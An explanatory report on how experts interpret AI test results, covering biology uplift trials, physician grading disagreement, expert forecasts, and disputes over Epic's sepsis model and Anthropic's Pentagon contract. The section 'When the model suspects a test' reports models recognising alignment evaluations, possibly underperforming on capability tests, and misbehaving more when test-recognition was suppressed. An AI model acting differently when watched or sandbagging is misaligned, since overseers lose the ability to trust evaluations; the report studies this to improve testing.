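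Such a formula normally needs a large number of past cases with known outcomes. A hospital may have them for sepsis, but nobody has them for epidemics caused with the help of AI. So no proven formula could replace the OpenAI group that weighs test scores against other evidence. Such a group can still write down before the tests how it will combine the scores, which at least stops it from weighing the same evidence differently for a model the company is keen to release.

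### Designing a realistic test

Experts are probably most useful before a test begins. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, agreed with a NIST draft that domain experts are especially valuable for describing likely threats, designing capability tests and red-teaming (trying to make a model do something harmful). They can also notice when a test measures the wrong thing. This is a common problem. NIST warns that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

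Two studies from February 2026 show how much the setting of a test matters. Both measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* tested novices on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, those with AI models scored 28% and those with only the internet scored 5%. Across all the tests, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

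Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, and the rest had only the internet. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

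Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the three most important tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 without it, 5 did (6.6%).

The computer tests were not necessarily wrong, since the two studies differ in more than the setting. But a virologist who saw only the scores from those tests would probably have expected AI to make a big difference in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* explains that it might not, because there is a large gap between describing a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups said that YouTube had helped them most, more than any single AI model, which suggests that they badly needed to see hands-on work demonstrated.

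The realistic tasks were so hard that few people in either group could finish them, so the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Even if 10 people with AI had succeeded and only 5 without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A good designer includes some goals that a reasonable share of participants will reach. The researchers had set intermediate milestones, and they later divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of them.

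Guidance on such trials is only just appearing. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the text may still change. The draft comes from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which also leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

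NIST covered automated tests of language models in a separate draft earlier in the year. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, that draft advises testers to quantify their uncertainty and qualify their claims. Separate documents make sense because a model's score and the help a person gets from it are different quantities. To measure uplift, testers also have to decide who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use and how long people get. In the laboratory trial, AI would have looked less useful if the comparison group had been able to ask an experienced colleague, and more useful if that group had not had the internet.

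### Reading the result

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how often physicians agree when they grade medical answers from AI. The data came from HealthBench, a large test of medical AI, and included 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician decided whether an answer met a written criterion, such as sending the patient to emergency care when necessary. Usually two physicians judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them.

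The physicians agreed in more than three cases out of four, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They passed 77% of the answers, and two people who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians' agreement was only about a third of the way from that rate to 100%.

Disagreement at this level can decide whether a system passes. Suppose two physicians grade 1,000 answers with roughly this level of disagreement. They both pass 660, both fail 115 and split on 225. The system scores 66% if an answer needs both votes to pass and 88.5% if it needs only one. A committee that required 80% would reject the system under the first rule and approve it under the second.

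Choosing different physicians would not reduce disagreement much. Only 2.4% of the variation in grades came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% came from differences between the criteria. The other 81.8% came from the individual case, how a particular physician reacted to it, and chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

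The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the ones in between. Some of this is inevitable because the researchers measured quality by the same votes, so answers that split the physicians were the ones rated in between. The pattern remained, though much weaker, when they corrected for this. It also fits older research they cite on breast biopsies, in which pathologists' readings matched 75% of the time overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. Experts are therefore least reliable when a system is close to its acceptance threshold, which is when a committee most wants their opinion.

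Clearer, more complete questions would reduce the disagreement among physicians a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a patient's message was ambiguous or left out important information, but no higher than usual when medicine had no clear answer. Physicians can apparently agree that a question is open, but they fill in missing details differently.

Experts on AI safety research agree about as often as the physicians do. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can pick the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and they estimated that a human would do so 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

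Agreement of 77% does not mean that experts are right 77% of the time. Suppose that each of two experts picks the better proposal with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives an a of about 0.87, so each expert would be right more often than the two agreed. But experts with the same training may make the same mistakes. If they all overrate proposals that use a fashionable method, they could agree 77% of the time while being right much less often, and nobody would find out unless somebody carried out both proposals.

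Anthropic has relied on its own staff to interpret evidence of this kind. One of its thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By late 2025 its models scored too well on the automated tests for the scores alone to rule this out, so the company asked staff who used the models every day whether they had reached the threshold.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff for Claude Opus 4.5's system card (a report published with the model) in November 2025, most of them among its heaviest users of the coding tool Claude Code. None thought the model could do a junior researcher's whole job. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it surveyed 16 staff, and none thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. A few had first given answers suggesting it could. Anthropic followed up with them and reported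 that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

These people knew the work and the model better than any outsider could, and their unanimity on the main question is some evidence. But there were very few of them, and they were employees judging whether their employer had crossed a threshold that would oblige it to do more. The follow-up was reasonable, but a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will find only the mistakes that made the model look too capable.

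In the same surveys, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must reflect different jobs, but people are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging their own speed.

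People can interpret even a well-run trial differently. Someone could summarise the laboratory trial as "AI did not help", but Hong and colleagues were more careful. They pooled the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. For models of mid-2025, this could somewhat reassure a regulator worried about a fivefold effect, but not one worried about a doubling, which is within the range.

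### From a result to real-world harm

A test result becomes a reason to hold back a model only when someone connects it to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that an impressive skill is dangerous only if it removes an obstacle on a credible path to harm. A virologist knows some of those obstacles but has no particular expertise in how many people want to cause an epidemic or how often police stop them.

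In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They also asked 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. If an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the estimate rose to 1.5%. That single test result would therefore raise the estimate by 1.2 percentage points, equivalent to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

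Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. A government that had timed its preparations to the experts' forecasts would have been at least five years late.

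The institute later studied the same danger in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial before the results were known. The table shows the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
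|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters predict better, but stronger evidence that knowing virology is not enough. A mistake like this can also spoil the next test, because a designer who expects 30% of novices to succeed without AI will set tasks that are too hard and recruit too few people.

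Experts expected AI to take much longer than it did to master questions about virology, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Because these errors go in opposite directions, a regulator can't correct for them with a simple rule, such as assuming that everything will happen sooner and be worse.

Their conditional estimates may also be unstable. By the time of the later survey, o3 had met the condition that the earlier forecasters expected to raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. Yet the median forecaster again put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the groups included different people, the definition of an outbreak had changed slightly, and companies had added safeguards between the surveys. But a developer that had planned to act on the 1.5% figure would have relied on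 an estimate that the later panel did not reproduce.

Forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. If a government had set a limit of 0.1% a year, the first group would have judged the risk to be well below the limit, and the second would have judged it to be at least ten times the limit.

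Learning the trial's result changed these estimates only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change may well have been sensible, since laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

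### Better ways to ask

Some of these problems come from how people consult experts. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person speaks first and the others adjust. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for avoiding this. In a common version, each expert privately writes a best estimate and a range. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, the experts discuss their reasons, and each then makes a second private estimate. The facilitator combines the second estimates by a rule fixed in advance, a practice that Meehl's research supports.

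Discussion often reveals that people have understood a question differently, as Anthropic's staff did with their threshold. It can also produce false agreement. Forecasts of the outbreak risk covered a much narrower range in Parry and colleagues' second survey, after participants had seen the trial's result and each other's forecasts. The survey cannot show whether participants learned something from the result or merely moved towards the others' forecasts.

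Combining experts' judgements works well when their errors are independent. If five physicians each have an 80% chance of grading an answer correctly, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Combining judgements helps much less when the experts share the same error. If 17 virologists all overestimate beginners, their average estimate will still be too high.

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method for giving more weight to experts who do better on test questions. He described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and researchers have since used it to study volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food poisoning. Each expert answers the real question and perhaps 10 or 20 test questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

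The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. The calibration score measures how well the expert's ranges match reality. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so 1 is the best possible score and a value near 0 means that the expert is almost certainly overconfident or biased. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a range such as 0% to 100% always contains the right answer but is of no use. The organisers multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight.

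Suppose three experts answer 20 such questions, then estimate what share of novices would complete a laboratory task with AI. On average, 2 of the 20 true values should fall outside a good expert's ranges. Assume that each expert's misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and that the remaining true values are split evenly above and below the expert's median estimates.

| Expert | True values outside the range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Share of total weight | Estimate |
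|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 44% | 10% |
| Ben | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.992 | 55% | 6% |
| Carla | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 1% | 40% |

A simple average of their estimates is about 19%. The weighted average is (0.44 × 10) + (0.55 × 6) + (0.01 × 40), or about 8%. Ben gets more weight than Ana because his ranges are much narrower and only slightly less reliable. Carla sounds the most certain but has almost no influence. The method does not consider reputation, so her weight would be the same even if she were the most distinguished scientist of the three.

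In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on questions they had not used to set the weights, and it was more accurate than simple averaging in most of 33 studies. An earlier, smaller check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen was inconclusive. Chance also affects the results with 20 questions, since a well-calibrated expert will sometimes miss 4.

Parry and colleagues did something similar with 12 questions whose answers became known. They picked the 15 most accurate forecasters, of whom 10 were superforecasters, 5 were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, somewhat lower than the 0.3% for all forecasters. It is hard to say whether the lower estimate was also better, because Cooke's method depends on finding questions with known answers that resemble the one that matters, and someone who can predict how students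 will do in a laboratory may have no special insight into terrorists.

### When the model suspects a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

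A restaurant inspector has the same difficulty when the kitchen staff recognise her. She can conclude from a clean kitchen that they know how to clean it, but not that they usually do.

An expert's decision about which test cases to count can greatly change the result. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test cases without misbehaving. If the cases are independent and typical of real use, testers can be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model identified 960 of the cases as possible tests, and an expert counts only the other 40, the same calculation gives a limit of about 7%, more than 20 times as high.

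That is probably too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It might also suspect a test during much of its real work, which would make the 960 cases fairly representative. But the 40 remaining cases could be unusual, or the model might have recognised the test in some of them without showing it. An expert cannot tell from the score which of these is true, even with years of experience in virology or medicine.

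Reassuring results lose the most value when a model suspects it is being watched. Misbehaviour is still a warning, although the model may have been reckless because it believed nothing real was at stake. In tests of ability, a model might do less than its best, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill than a high score is that it has one.

Testers can partly make up for a model's ability to recognise tests by making the tests more like real work, comparing the results with records of how people use the model, and examining the model's internal workings. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An expert who reads alignment results now needs to know how often the model suspected a test and whether checks found that this affected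 its behaviour, because a pass rate without that information supports a much weaker conclusion than it appears to.

### What would settle it

The simplest evidence would be a record of predictions. Before each important test, developers and assessors could ask their experts to write down the results they expect, with ranges, and publish these predictions afterwards. Within a few years they would know whose ranges were too narrow and whether virologists are worse than superforecasters at predicting what beginners can do. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already made some predictions that researchers could check by repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast is that 7% of novices with AI would complete the main tasks using 2026 models, and 11% using 2030 models. A result of 30% would show that they had overcorrected after their first mistake.

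Researchers could separately measure how consistently experts interpret results by giving several panels the same test report and comparing their verdicts. The panels would not know which company built the model or where its threshold lies. If they nearly always agreed, a committee could reasonably rely on a single panel. If they split on half of the borderline models, the committee would need several panels, or a rule to treat borderline models as if they had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

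Comparing test results with what happens after release would also help. If testers predict that a model will give one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, its developer can count how many it gives in use. Doing this for 20 models would show whether test results still predict behaviour after release when models may detect that they are being tested.

None of this can directly check an estimate of the yearly risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers can check only some of the steps leading to the catastrophe, such as how many novices can complete each stage of the laboratory work. Accurate estimates of those steps would justify more trust in the total, but errors multiply. If an estimate is the product of five probabilities and each is twice as high as it should be, the total is 32 times too high.

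## How developers and deployers see the same system differently

A developer and a hospital can both have competent experts read the same test report and still disagree about whether a system is good enough. NIST expects such differences because people's roles affect how they see a system, but it gives no examples.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, some are about values, and many are about both. If a developer says that its sepsis alarm catches 85% of cases and a hospital says 60%, they can settle the question by agreeing on what counts as a case and running the alarm on the same patients. But if both accept that the alarm catches 60% of cases and gives three false alarms for every real one, they may still disagree about whether catching those cases justifies the false alarms, and more testing won't settle that.

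### Sources of disagreement

A developer and a deployer can disagree about how well a system works because they tested it on different patients, and both can be right about their own. Epic Systems, whose records software many US hospitals use, supplies a sepsis alarm. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the alarm did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. A developer that tested it on healthier patients would have reported a better figure without being dishonest.

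Developers and deployers may also use different metrics. Epic's sepsis alarm calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days gets almost 300 scores. A developer might count the patient's sepsis as detected if any score before its onset was high enough. A nurse is more likely to ask whether the alarm that has just sounded means sepsis in the next few hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines the difference between scoring an alarm by patient and by prediction.

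Each side also has information the other lacks. The developer knows how it trained the model and may know how the model performs for other customers, while the hospital knows that its laboratory takes two hours to return a blood count. Sharing this information can resolve some factual disagreements, but not a disagreement about how bad each kind of error is.

Incentives affect which evidence people look for. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84%. People approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The payments may have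 made the software too strict, or it may simply have left the unclear cases to people, but a vendor paid this way has little reason to find out which.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, tested it on their own hospital's records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

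| | Epic | University of Michigan team |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 405,000 patient encounters | 38,455 hospital stays |
| How they identified sepsis | Billing codes | Criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the team's figure of 0.63 means the model was fairly poor at ranking septic patients above the others. The team set the alarm to sound at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. It sounded in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and caught 843 cases of sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one real case. It missed another 1,709 cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

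Epic disputed the findings, and Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes its reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold. Epic said that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, that a higher one would be better for attending physicians and nurses, and that each health system needs to set its own. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about false alarms. However, a higher threshold could not have caught more cases, and would probably have missed more than the 67% missed at the lower one. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the lower AUC, which does not depend on it.

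Different definitions help explain why Epic, the tool's developer, and the Michigan team reached different results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

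The first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so the timing of its predictions matters. If a physician suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score might jump at 12:15. If the patient then meets the formal criteria at three o'clock, a researcher who counts that score will credit the model with a warning almost three hours early, even though the physician already suspected sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUC was 0.62 when they counted predictions up to the time when patients met the criteria. When they left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's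 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Epic and the Michigan team also drew different conclusions from the same undisputed number. The alarm had identified 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers noted that this was only 7% of sepsis cases, while Epic described them as patients the hospital might otherwise have missed.

Here the disagreement is mostly about values. The alarm catches 843 cases and raises 6,128 false alarms. If every catch is a benefit, the alarm is worth having when a miss is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If only the 183 cases that clinicians weren't already treating count, 6,788 alarms achieved nothing, and a miss has to be more than about 37 times as bad. Hospital records can show how many patients were in each group, but not whether one earlier treatment justifies 37 interruptions.

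### The second model

In 2022, Epic released a new version that trains on each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, a definition common in research that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and got similar results. The new version did better than the first at every site and on every measure.

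The developer and the outside researchers now roughly agreed on the AUC, but the alarm was still more useful in some health systems than in others. The table shows the results when each health system's alarm was set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
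| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores followed by sepsis within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital could not safely copy another hospital's threshold. At Michigan, a setting of 35 would have caught far fewer cases than it did at MetroHealth. The third and fourth rows describe the same alarm at the same setting. A developer could accurately say that a quarter of the patients the alarm flagged at Emory developed sepsis, and a nurse there that only one high score in 25 was followed by sepsis within four hours.

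The last row may surprise a buyer. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the septic patients. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches only 42% of all septic patients. The exclusion is fair in a comparison of two models, and no alarm could give much warning for someone septic within an hour of arriving. But a hospital that expects the alarm to catch 60% of its cases would be disappointed.

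Changing the definition of sepsis can change a model's results even when the hospital and the model stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition (AUC 0.85), and 2,366 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality (AUC 0.94). The model ranked patients best under Medicare's definition, but its alarms were right most often under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition includes more cases.

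With the alarm set at 9, the system caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 19% of the other patients. That is about 42,000 flagged patients in five and a half months, or 28 a day at each hospital, and roughly three of those 28 had sepsis or would develop it. A hospital manager can plan staffing around those numbers, which is hard to do with an AUC.

Epic's other prediction tools have had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found lower and much more variable AUCs in external tests than Epic had reported. The review mostly covers older versions, so it is weaker evidence about the models Epic now trains locally.

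### Disclosure comes and goes

US regulators tried to give deployers more of the information that developers have. From January 2025, developers of certified health records software had to tell users 31 things about each predictive tool in it, including who had paid for the tool, which uses were out of scope, and what data the developer had used to train and test it (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). With this information, a hospital committee in 2018 could have asked why Epic was using billing codes to identify sepsis.

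On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that ends the requirement on 28 December. ONC had originally proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It eventually dropped 14, but still chose to end these disclosures.

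Nonalgorithmic reports the office's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the people who buy software and oversee its safety, not bedside clinicians. This seems right, because a committee can refuse to buy a model if its training data is a concern, while a nurse treating a patient can't do much about it. Hospitals can still demand the same details in their contracts, though a small hospital may struggle to get them from a large supplier.

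### One test, two pictures

The choice of metric can change how reliable a general-purpose model appears, even when everyone accepts the same test answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

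The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The stricter metric estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. Suppose a model is right on every try at three of the questions but gets the fourth wrong once. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries at the fourth question leave out the mistake, so the group's consistency score is 33%.

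If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The actual average of 86% is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A deployer could, for example, have a person check anything the model reads from an image.

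Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters and reads each one before sending it can probably accept 97%. A hospital that wants a model to read 16 medicine labels in a row with nobody checking should care more about the 86%. Developers do not always prefer the flattering number, since Kelly and colleagues all work for Google, which makes some of the models they tested.

Both percentages probably understate how well the models handle ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it. The models also compare better with people than the title suggests, because individual human testers, working with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, got 90.8% of the original questions right.

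### What surveys show

Some survey evidence suggests that people who build AI have different priorities from everyone else. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online workers and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners considered values such as fairness, privacy and safety less important overall than the representative sample did, and emphasised different ones.

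The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, found that the two groups agreed on some questions and disagreed on others. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. But 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. The experts were also more optimistic overall, with 56% expecting AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

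The two surveys are decent evidence that builders and the public differ, though the size of the gap depends on the question. They are much weaker evidence for NIST's statement about developers and deployers, because neither treated deployers as a separate group. A hospital's head nurse, for example, is not an AI practitioner but knows far more about alarms than most of the public. The OECD survey is slightly more relevant because it found that private-sector respondents were less keen to report crossed thresholds to a public body, but it did not separate companies that build AI from those that use it.

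People's answers also depend on which system they have in mind. Someone who generally ranks privacy above accuracy may put accuracy first for an alarm that could save her life. A better survey would ask a developer's staff and its customers' staff about one system that both know well. It would have them choose between specific options, such as ten more false alarms a day or one more missed case a month.

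### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the sepsis dispute, people at a hospital that used the model doubted it more than its developer did, whereas in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the developer was more cautious.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally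 determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each prohibition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That claim is largely factual, so tests could support or undermine it, and it might stop being true as models improve. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and more reliable models would not resolve that objection.

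The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government also considered Anthropic's ability to influence its own models a security risk, and that the appeals court accepted this.

Both positions have some merit. A commander needs to know that software will not reject a command halfway through an operation, and an elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how a country defends itself. But a law written before these models existed may permit uses that legislators never considered, and a developer that believes its product is unsafe for a purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract and bought from another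 supplier, but the designation went further by restricting defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had made them under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the ruling as a finding that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Both rulings could stand because they concern separate designations.

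On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

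The courts have been deciding whether the government acted within its powers. A final ruling for either side could leave unanswered the separate question of whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### Effects on decisions to deploy

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of a disagreement between developer and deployer changing a decision. The two sides disagreed about the terms of use, not a test score, and the dispute stopped a deployment that both had wanted.

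The sepsis model is a better example of how hospitals respond to bad test results, and they responded slowly. The University of Michigan's hospital used the first model for live alerts until late 2024, more than three years after the university's own researchers published their criticism of it. In August 2025, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Hospitals seem to have been more willing to replace the alarm than to do without one. Wong and colleagues say they could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

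A hospital may have good reason to keep using a weak alarm. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, in which emergency department staff and a pharmacist received warnings from Epic's first sepsis model for one group of patients. That group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. A model with a mediocre AUC can apparently help if someone has time to act on its warnings, although the trial covered only one hospital's emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict than on the wards.

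Epic's new version addressed several of the critics' complaints, so outside testing may have improved the product, though Epic might have made the same changes anyway. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

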